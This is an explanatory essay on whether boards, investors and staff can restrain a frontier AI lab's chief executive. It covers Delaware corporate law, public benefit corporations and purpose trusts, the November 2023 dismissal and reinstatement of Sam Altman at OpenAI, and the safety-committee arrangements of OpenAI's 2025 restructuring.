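# Whether corporate boards, investors and employees can restrain a frontier AI lab's chief executive

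## Who can legally overrule or remove a chief executive

Corporate governance is the set of laws, contracts and customs that determine who runs a company and who can stop them. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general AI systems. Their governance also determines who can hold back a powerful model or replace the executive who wants to release it. Private checks on a chief executive come from directors, shareholders, trustees or staff, while public oversight comes from government bodies such as regulators, attorneys general, courts and legislatures.

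A lab's chief executive may come to direct systems of great economic and political weight. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive or a designated alternative already decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although a committee of the company's nonprofit parent has authority to halt a release. Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that outside laws did not yet limit the companies building it, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the company's outside counsel (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). Advocates of state control claim that directors, shareholders and staff cannot restrain such a chief executive, so a government should own or direct the most advanced projects.

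### The chain of authority

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, as are many large US companies, so Delaware law is the standard case. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company day to day.

Shareholders act mainly through the annual meeting, which is held chiefly to elect directors. The commentary in Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211* describes that vote as their biggest influence on how the company runs. They do not vote on who should be chief executive, so a majority that wants a new one has to elect directors who will make the change or remove the directors who refuse to. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, whose members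 come up for election in different years. Shareholders can remove those directors only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

The board has more direct power over the chief executive. It manages the company or directs those who do, and the bylaws or the board itself set the duties and terms of officers, including the chief executive. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, counts hiring and firing executive officers among a board's ordinary business decisions. The same authority lets directors overrule a chief executive without dismissing anyone. They can forbid a product's release by resolution, or give the decision to a committee of directors, which may exercise most of the board's powers.

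A minority of a company's directors can sometimes dismiss its chief executive. By default, a majority of all directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can pass a motion. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore hold a valid meeting, and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. The charter or bylaws may require a larger quorum or majority. Directors can also act in writing without a meeting, but only if all of them consent, so a chief executive who sits on the board can force a meeting by refusing.

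Such a chief executive also keeps the board seat after losing the job, because only shareholders can remove a director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that directors cannot remove a fellow director, and Delaware's Court of Chancery repeated that rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* in 2010.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else's interest or for a stated purpose. In an ordinary company, they owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests first and requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that management obeys the law. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that an unconflicted majority of the board made in good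 faith and with due care, even if it turned out badly. *The Delaware Way* puts the usual threshold for breaching the duty of care at gross negligence. The business judgment rule protects a board whether it dismisses a chief executive or declines to, so a lawsuit is rarely a practical way to reverse either decision.

Employment alone gives staff no say over directors or the chief executive, though employees who own voting shares can vote like any other shareholder. Most employment contracts in the United States allow either side to end the job at will. Employees can leave, and in a business that depends on scarce skills, a large group leaving together can matter more than a vote.

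### Four forms that change the chain

When a nonprofit controls a business, the nonprofit's board picks the business's directors, and investors in the business may have no vote on either board. OpenAI used this structure from 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into the venture by 2024 without a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to an article in The Conversation by a scholar of nonprofit accountability. Nonprofit directors may not take a share of the earnings, so they have one less motive to side with a chief executive who wants growth. But a nonprofit also has no shareholders who could replace its directors. In many nonprofits the sitting directors choose their own successors, and a state attorney general is the main outside party with power to intervene.

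Under this form, the right to appoint directors matters more than the size of the stake. The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26 percent of the business after its 2025 restructuring, but it appoints every director, so it controls the board regardless of the size of its stake. The article for The Conversation acknowledges this right but still treats the 26 percent holding as a surrender of nearly three-quarters of the Foundation's control.

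A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a wider legal purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits named in the charter. The board can therefore give up profit for safety and cite the statute as its reason.

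The duty is much harder to use against directors who do not want to act. A director meets it by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Members of the public have no claim because, under the statute, directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the stated benefit. The company must report its progress toward that benefit only every two years, and only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

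Shareholders who want to sue to enforce the balance must also hold, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares or, if the shares are listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report on Anthropic's filing to go public, gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Two percent of a private company worth that much is $30 billion, which only the largest investors could assemble. Once the company lists its shares, shareholders with $2 million worth can sue, but the lenient test for directors stays the same.

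Supervoting shares can give a founder control of the shareholder vote. They carry more votes than their economic stake would give, and founders usually hold them. The Delaware Code sets one vote per share as the default but lets a company's charter depart from it. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *b* of all shares has a majority of votes when 10*b* is greater than 1 − *b*, that is, when *b* exceeds one-eleventh, or about 9.1 percent. A charter can also give most of the votes to a single share. Anthropic's seven co-founders together direct a share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

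If the chief executive holds such shares, the board can still dismiss them, but they can then vote as a shareholder to replace the board with one that will reverse the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* cites SpaceX, whose recent public offering concentrated power in Elon Musk, as an example of control by one person.

Stock exchanges classify a listed company as controlled if one holder or group elects most of its directors. A controlled company may skip some of the exchange's governance rules, including the requirement for an independent committee to nominate directors. The holder can be a trust rather than a founder.

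Minority shareholders can still sue over deals in which a controlling shareholder has a personal interest, but their legal position is weaker than it once was. *The Delaware Way* describes a searching review of fairness in major transactions with a controlling shareholder, even where the company has used procedural protections. Under the current Delaware Code, however, such a transaction is protected from fiduciary claims if a properly informed committee of disinterested directors approves it in good faith, or if disinterested shareholders vote for it, unless the deal takes the company private. These rules concern self-dealing, so they offer little to a shareholder who objects that the founder is taking reckless risks with a technology.

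The last form is the purpose trust, which pursues a purpose instead of paying named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries watch the trustees and can take them to court. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a purpose trust is valid without an identifiable beneficiary, and a person appointed by its terms may enforce it. A 2025 act named that person the "enforcer" and applied many of the rules for other fiduciaries to the role, according to the law firm Morris Nichols's *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025). Whoever writes the trust's terms therefore chooses who may enforce it. Anthropic's trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, according to Morley and colleagues. As with the PBC, the people the purpose is meant to benefit cannot sue to enforce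 it.

A purpose trust can restrain a chief executive only if it holds some power over the company, usually through a special class of shares. A Delaware charter may give one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Other shareholders, including founders, cannot vote them out merely for opposing the chief executive. But the trustees' power is indirect, because they choose the directors and the directors have to do any overruling.

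### Four questions for every case

A company's charter shows who may overrule or remove the chief executive, but not whether they will act or whether their decision will hold. Whether a body can restrain the chief executive depends on four things: whether it has the legal power to overrule or remove that person, whether it has enough information to know when it should, whether it is willing to do so, and whether its decision can survive the reaction of those the company depends on.

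Legal power is the easiest kind to establish, though the documents can leave gaps. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker in an interview about Anthropic's prospectus that he had seen no explicit requirement that decisions such as the release of a dangerous model go to the board. A board can use its general authority over the company to make such a decision itself, but only if it knows the decision is coming.

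Directors learn most of what they know about the company from the management they supervise. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, but directors are still expected to read those reports critically. That is difficult when the report is a technical evaluation written by someone who works for the chief executive. A board with its own advisers, or with direct contact with the people who test the models, is much better placed to do this. Outsiders have even less information than directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because so little has to be public.

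Directors' willingness to overrule or remove a chief executive depends partly on character and partly on money. They may owe their seats to the chief executive or admire what that person has built, and they may own stock. Under the Delaware Code, owning stock in a public benefit corporation (PBC) does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in weighing profit against the public benefit, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. The law can therefore treat a director as disinterested even when much of that director's wealth depends on the next model's release.

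A board's decision to dismiss a chief executive also has to last. A lab needs researchers, investors and a supplier of computing power, and each can withdraw on its own terms. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from staff and investors led to his return four days later. Directors who expect a dismissal to be reversed may never attempt it.

An invented case shows how a board can have the power, the information and the will to dismiss a chief executive and still fail on the last question. Larkfield is a lab with five directors, one of whom is its chief executive. Its head of testing brings the other four logs showing that the chief executive told the board a new model had passed a safety test it had failed, and then ordered its release. The four directors check the logs with an outside expert and call a proper meeting, where the board votes four to one to dismiss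 her.

Larkfield also has ten weeks of cash left and a funding round due to close within the month. The lead investor suspends the round the next morning. The company that rents Larkfield its chips asks for payment in advance. Of 800 technical staff, 600 sign a letter threatening to join a rival, which has offered to match their pay. None of them has seen the logs, which the board's lawyers have advised against publishing. The directors would probably win any lawsuit, but the company would be left unable to train a model. On the sixth day they reinstate the chief executive, and three directors resign.

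The staff could also have used their leverage against her. If the same 600 people had read the logs and threatened to quit unless she left, even a timid board would have had a strong reason to dismiss her.

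## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's directors had most of what the directors of the invented Larkfield had: the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, written evidence against him and enough votes. They dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Four days later, late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco, they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted him out gave up their seats. Some accounts say five days because it was already Wednesday in most of the world. The directors explained very little that week, but sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached a jury in 2026, has since supplied much of what they left out.

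### Six directors and four votes

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had authority over the company. OpenAI (2023), in announcing the dismissal, described the nonprofit as the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three more directors had left earlier in 2023, and nobody had replaced them.

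The three outside directors were one vote short of a majority until Sutskever joined them. Under Delaware's default quorum, they could not even have held a valid meeting if the insiders had stayed away. Unlike the directors of an ordinary Delaware company, those of OpenAI's nonprofit could remove one another, so the same four could dismiss Altman as chief executive and also remove him from the board.

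中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's account of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel that Friday, about to watch a Formula 1 race. Hao based the book on more than 300 interviews, including some with over 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees. On a video call, Sutskever told Altman that the board had fired him and would announce it shortly. Altman asked how he could help. Every director except Brockman was on the call, according to a timeline that Brockman posted that night. A few minutes later, Sutskever told Brockman that he had lost his board seat but could keep his job. Brockman resigned the same day.

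The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. The board said it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said it would look for a permanent one.

The directors gave neither the public nor the staff an example of what Altman had concealed. Murati had learned of the decision only the night before, and the rest of the management team found out around the same time as the public. Microsoft learned of it moments before the announcement. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees in a memo that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance or the company's financial, safety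 or security practices. Employees had therefore heard an unexplained accusation from directors most of them barely knew and a reassurance from a manager they worked with.

### The case against Altman

Most of the directors' evidence came from two of Altman's senior colleagues, Sutskever and Murati. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman, written at their request. He began it by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another, and he wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He testified that most of the screenshots of messages in the memo came from Murati. He kept the memo from the full board because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

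*OpenAI #16*, from the newsletter thezvi, draws on an April 2026 New Yorker investigation and describes a larger, seventy-page file of Slack messages that Sutskever assembled to show why neither Altman nor Brockman should run OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he also wrote a separate memo about Brockman, which may explain the difference in size.

The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever had not witnessed some of the episodes in it, and he conceded in the deposition that he had relied on Murati's account of them without checking with the other people involved. However, he said at the trial that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

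The directors' best-supported complaint concerns safety approvals. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. In a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip this review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*; Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The journalist Keach Hagey had reported in 2025 that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that Murati had checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know how Altman had got that impression.

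Murati heard the statement herself and described it under oath. She now runs a competing lab, Thinking Machines, so she has a commercial interest in how people see Altman, but she had no rival company when she passed her screenshots to Sutskever in 2023. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers rather than misled her. Even so, a board that relies on a safety review needs to know when the chief executive has wrongly told a senior colleague that the review does not apply.

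In a May 2024 interview with the TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes were working. In one example reported by Hagey, Altman told the board that the safety reviewers had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that they had approved only one.

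She also said that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in AI startups, although he regularly described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The company did not dispute that he legally owned the fund, but said the arrangement was temporary and brought him no personal gain. It changed the ownership in 2024. Even if he gained nothing, he should have told the directors about the fund, because they were judging his independence.

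The complaint about late information became the best known, largely because the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, a detail that Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, put in the headline. Toner repeated this to the Swiss broadcaster SRF in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, where she took it as a sign of how fast companies make decisions under competitive pressure. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, replied in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This fairly answers the charge that Altman hid a momentous launch, since few people at OpenAI expected one, but it does not explain why the board of a company whose mission was the safe development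 of AI had no routine for hearing about releases.

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's. She says that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. By then the outside directors were already discussing whether to replace him. This quarrel made the question urgent and gave them an alleged lie that they could check by comparing what he had told each of them.

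Toner and McCauley testified to the jury about the decision in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Toner described a pattern of poor candour, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. She had told SRF that the directors were not getting the information they needed to do their job, and that they could not do it without trusting the chief executive.

Altman said in May 2024 that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. thezvi quotes the New Yorker's account of a tense call after the dismissal, in which the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception and he replied, "I can't change my personality." He has said he does not recall the remark but has not denied it. Taylor and Summers wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him highly forthcoming. Those months came after his return, when he faced a better-known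 board and an outside investigation, so their account is evidence of how he treated the new directors, while the old directors' complaints concerned 2022 and 2023.

The directors had specific concerns, though much of their evidence was second-hand and no single episode would clearly have compelled them to act. Their case depended on the episodes taken together. That kind of case is hard to make in a press release, especially when the main witness has not agreed to speak publicly.

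### Why a lawful decision did not hold

Senior researchers began to leave within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three people besides Brockman left on the first night, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. At a staff meeting on the afternoon of the dismissal, an employee asked Sutskever whether this was a coup. He answered that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

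Altman flew back to San Francisco and set up in his house what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile", in the account that thezvi quotes. Altman says he had meant to accept the decision until others fought it. Going by his call logs, he says, he spent over half of each day on the telephone. Investors, including Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures, also pressed for his return, but none of them had a vote on the nonprofit's board.

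Murati, the interim chief executive, was the directors' link to the company, but they lost her support almost immediately. She was exchanging messages with Altman, and when he asked whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune's account of the trial exhibits. She soon began trying to bring him back. Even then, the directors did not tell staff that some of their most detailed evidence had come from her. Hagey reported that they felt unable to reveal her role.

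Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that she had supported Altman's return because OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report. She had given the same reason under oath. This reason is compatible with her belief that Altman had misled her, so her support for his return is not evidence that she had changed her mind about his honesty. Toner was less generous in her own deposition, saying that Murati had been watching to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind.

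On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. The directors had also asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about taking over and merging the two companies, but he declined. Shear had no following inside OpenAI and had played no part in the decision he had to defend. He promised an investigation, and Bloomberg reported that he was prepared to leave if the directors could not show him documents supporting their case. A successor who already led part of the company and had agreed in advance to stay would have given the staff a familiar leader to unite behind.

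Hours after Shear's appointment, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. Microsoft told OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them, and one of its senior executives said publicly that it would match their pay.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to resign credible. Seven hundred people cannot easily move to a new employer in a week, and a start-up could not have given them the computing power to continue their work. Microsoft could have, because OpenAI already trained and ran its models on Microsoft's machines, and a large part of Microsoft's investment took the form of credits for computing time. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so staff who left could probably have continued similar work on the same kind of equipment. Microsoft never publicly threatened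 to cut OpenAI off, and Nadella said he remained committed to the partnership. He did not need to make such a threat, because if the staff had left, the directors would have had few people to run the company, and its largest investor would have employed most of the people who had built its models.

On Monday the staff published an open letter demanding that every current director resign after appointing new independent directors, and that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. They complained that the directors had never provided evidence for their allegations. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志, and Sutskever signed as well.

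Reported signature counts differ because people kept adding their names. Early copies had about 500 signatures. 凤凰网科技 later reported more than 700 out of about 770 employees, or at least 91 percent. Taylor has said over 95 percent, which would be at least 732 people. The two later figures are compatible, and both mean nearly everyone signed.

The number of signatures alone does not show why employees signed. Many held units that entitled them to a share of future profits, and Thrive was about to lead a deal that would let them sell some of these units at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that deal in doubt. Employees with large holdings could lose life-changing sums if the board held firm, and could hope to recover them if he returned.

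Toner gave two further reasons why employees signed in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. Staff heard that they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the destruction of the company, and many were afraid to oppose a man who might soon be their boss again. That fear grows as more people sign, because the holdouts are easy to identify once nine in ten colleagues have signed. In a podcast interview in November 2026, Altman instead attributed the 700 employees' support to a group of people who shared a mission, and said it was not about him in particular, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). All of these motives probably played a part, but the signatures don't show which of them led each person to sign.

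Sutskever had misjudged how the staff would react. He testified that he had not expected employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. On Monday he said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority without him. No court, shareholder or regulator had ordered them to do anything.

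Part of the remaining pressure on the directors was legal. In an interview that Robison (2023) covered in December 2023, Toner said a company lawyer had warned that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if they stayed on and OpenAI fell apart. She disagreed because the nonprofit's duty was to its mission, not the survival of the business. In their letter to the board, employees gave a harsher version of this position, writing that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever recalled Toner saying something similar. This is a defensible reading of a nonprofit director's duty, but it gave employees a strong reason not to trust the board with their jobs.

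The two sides settled on Tuesday night. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not, for the moment, to the board. The departing directors also secured an outside investigation. When Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November, OpenAI announced that Microsoft, which had learned of the dismissal at the last moment, would now have a non-voting observer on the board.

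### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, with Taylor and Summers overseeing the work. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024.

The lawyers concluded that the dismissal happened because the relationship between Altman and the directors had broken down and trust had been lost. They found that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it, a finding also reported in 24 Канал's Ukrainian retrospective *Удар від своїх*. They criticised the directors for acting hastily, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. OpenAI's new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat.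 It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline.

According to OpenAI's summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor cited this finding in 2024 when he replied to Toner's interview. Yet Murati's testimony concerns a safety review, and Toner complained about misleading information on safety processes. Most likely, the directors had decided that they could not believe what Altman told them about how the company checked its models, without having decided that a particular model was dangerous. Similarly, Shear wrote when he took the job that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. But a board that cannot trust reports about safety checks still has a safety problem, even if nobody has yet released anything harmful.

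Outsiders cannot test the firm's reasoning. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, who co-wrote the New Yorker investigation, says the review produced no written report. The lawyers presented their findings orally, and the public received about 800 words. The people who commissioned the review also owed their seats to the settlement that had restored Altman. None of this makes the findings wrong, and the two main ones, that the board acted lawfully but badly, fit the later testimony well. But the claim that Altman's conduct did not require removal is a judgment, and readers can assess it only from a summary provided by the company he runs.

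### Bad handling, weak structure or a justified correction

Critics have plenty of support for their view that the old board mishandled a decision that could have succeeded. Sutskever himself testified that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced. The directors could have commissioned an investigation before they voted, found out whether Murati would stand by them once the staff objected, or waited until after the share sale. Most importantly, they could have made public two or three of the incidents they had confirmed.

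Toner argues that secrecy was unavoidable. The directors believed that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything, so they told almost no one except their lawyers. His long days on the telephone that weekend suggest that they were right. But secrecy was necessary only until the vote. From Friday afternoon Altman knew everything about the dismissal except the evidence, while the staff knew almost nothing, and continued silence mainly hurt the board. The need for surprise explains why the board did not warn Microsoft, but it does not explain why employees still had no examples on Monday.

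Others conclude that the nonprofit's power was never real and that the decision would have failed however well the board handled it. The directors still had their legal majority when they gave in, but investors and staff controlled what the company needed to operate. The board had allowed this dependence to grow over four years by approving the partnership that placed OpenAI's computing with one supplier and a pay system that tied employees' wealth to the company's value.

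The board did have some power over Altman. It removed him from his job for four days and from his board seat for almost four months, and it obtained an investigation that he probably would not have chosen. Without dismissing him, it could also have required its own approval for every major release, or hired someone to report to it directly from the safety teams. Employees would have found it much harder to threaten mass resignation over a new reporting line than over his dismissal. Such rules might have failed too, since Altman would have had to carry them out and the directors doubted his honesty. But a direct source of information would have reduced that problem, and the directors' best evidence came from such sources.

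OpenAI's nonprofit form was probably not the main cause of its board's reversal either. In November 2026 the chip designer Nvidia, an ordinary listed company, announced the immediate departure of its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, and then reinstated him. Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* argues that Nvidia's directors lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's had. It also suggests that Huang's loyalty to President Donald Trump helped him, so the pressures on the two boards differed. Still, Nvidia's board reversed itself quickly even though its shareholders had votes.

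The remaining possibility is that staff and investors corrected a real mistake by the board. They knew the company better than three part-time directors did, and they had reason to think that the dismissal would wreck it. Murati's judgment matters here because she was well aware of Altman's faults. On this view, private checks worked in November 2023, with employees and investors restraining the board.

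The staff could not have been judging the accusations, because they had not seen them. They were judging whether OpenAI would survive without Altman and whether they would lose their jobs and money. They may have been right. But a chief executive can be both indispensable and untruthful, and a check that protects him because he is indispensable will be weakest when he is most powerful. Investors had the same interest in continuity, and neither group had the directors' duty to the mission.

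The board's poor handling of the dismissal best explains why it lost so quickly and completely. Its mistakes were ordinary, but they were enough to defeat a lawful majority because the company depended on Altman, its staff and Microsoft. A better-prepared board might have won, particularly with Murati on its side, but it would still have needed the consent of people who had no vote. Advocates of state control are therefore right that directors' legal power to dismiss a chief executive is not enough by itself, though the case does not prove that such a dismissal must fail.

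In November 2026 Nilay Patel, the host of The Verge's podcast Decoder, asked Toner whether she would vote to dismiss Altman again. She answered "of course" and added that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she would not rest hopes for the future on one person's trustworthiness and wants different structures that involve more people. In 2024 she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments had to regulate AI companies. She told SRF that companies should disclose what they do and how they make decisions, and that independent auditors should be able to test whether the companies do what they claim.

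## OpenAI's nonprofit control after the 2025 restructuring

Less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit parent's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI says its beneficiaries are all of humanity.

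After pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would instead keep control of a new public benefit corporation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, acknowledged that OpenAI had changed its plan in discussion with the two states. When the restructuring closed in late October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

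### What the two states secured

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N, and not through its 26 percent stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds those shares, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or weaken the Class N rights.

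Directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests, including the public benefit. Under OpenAI's charter, however, directors deciding safety and security questions may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. A director who votes to delay a dangerous model can therefore tell an investor who complains about lost revenue that the charter barred directors from considering shareholders' financial interests.

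The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Because the committee's remit covers both the development and release of models, this right should also apply to decisions about training and testing.

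Several terms let the states monitor the company after the restructuring. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to any amendment that would remove its right to appoint directors. The memorandum gives him no veto, but he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and take a dispute to a San Francisco court. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

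The size of the Foundation's stake gives the charity a large interest in the company's growth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It had begun that year with about $14 million.

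Halting a release could reduce the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, and so the money available for grants. Even without putting investors' profits ahead of the mission, the Foundation's directors could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation serves the mission better. The rule against considering shareholders' interests does not remove the temptation to allow the release, because the Foundation is one of the largest shareholders.

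### How a release decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, governs the early steps of a release decision. Staff test a new model for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws. An internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses which risk thresholds the model has crossed and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or his delegate decides whether to release the model.

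The Decoder reported in 2024, when the Safety and Security Committee became an independent body, that senior managers brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can accept management's decision, ask for more evidence, require further safeguards or stop the release. If management defied the committee, the Foundation's board could replace the company's directors with people who would enforce the order or dismiss the chief executive.

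If the company needs the committee's approval, it has to bring its decision to the committee and wait, but if the committee can only halt what the company is doing, it first has to find out about it. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which arrangement applies from day to day.

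The committee also judges a model largely on evidence that management produced. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and AI policy advocates that campaigned against the restructuring, found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, but they could in principle demand help. The company must supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

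OpenAI has split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved its biological and cyber specialists into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for this change, which is that a central team's warnings can go unread and that specialists who work beside the engineers may catch problems earlier. The change may well improve the engineering, but it is less helpful to a part-time committee, which can no longer directly question a single team whose whole job was to assess the worst risks.

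### Two boards with nine directors in common

Nine of the eleven people on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement. The two who don't are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano.

The memorandum names Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair of the Safety and Security Committee, and bars whoever holds that post from sitting on the company's board. He may attend all meetings of the board and its committees, and he receives everything the directors receive, including information on safety and security.

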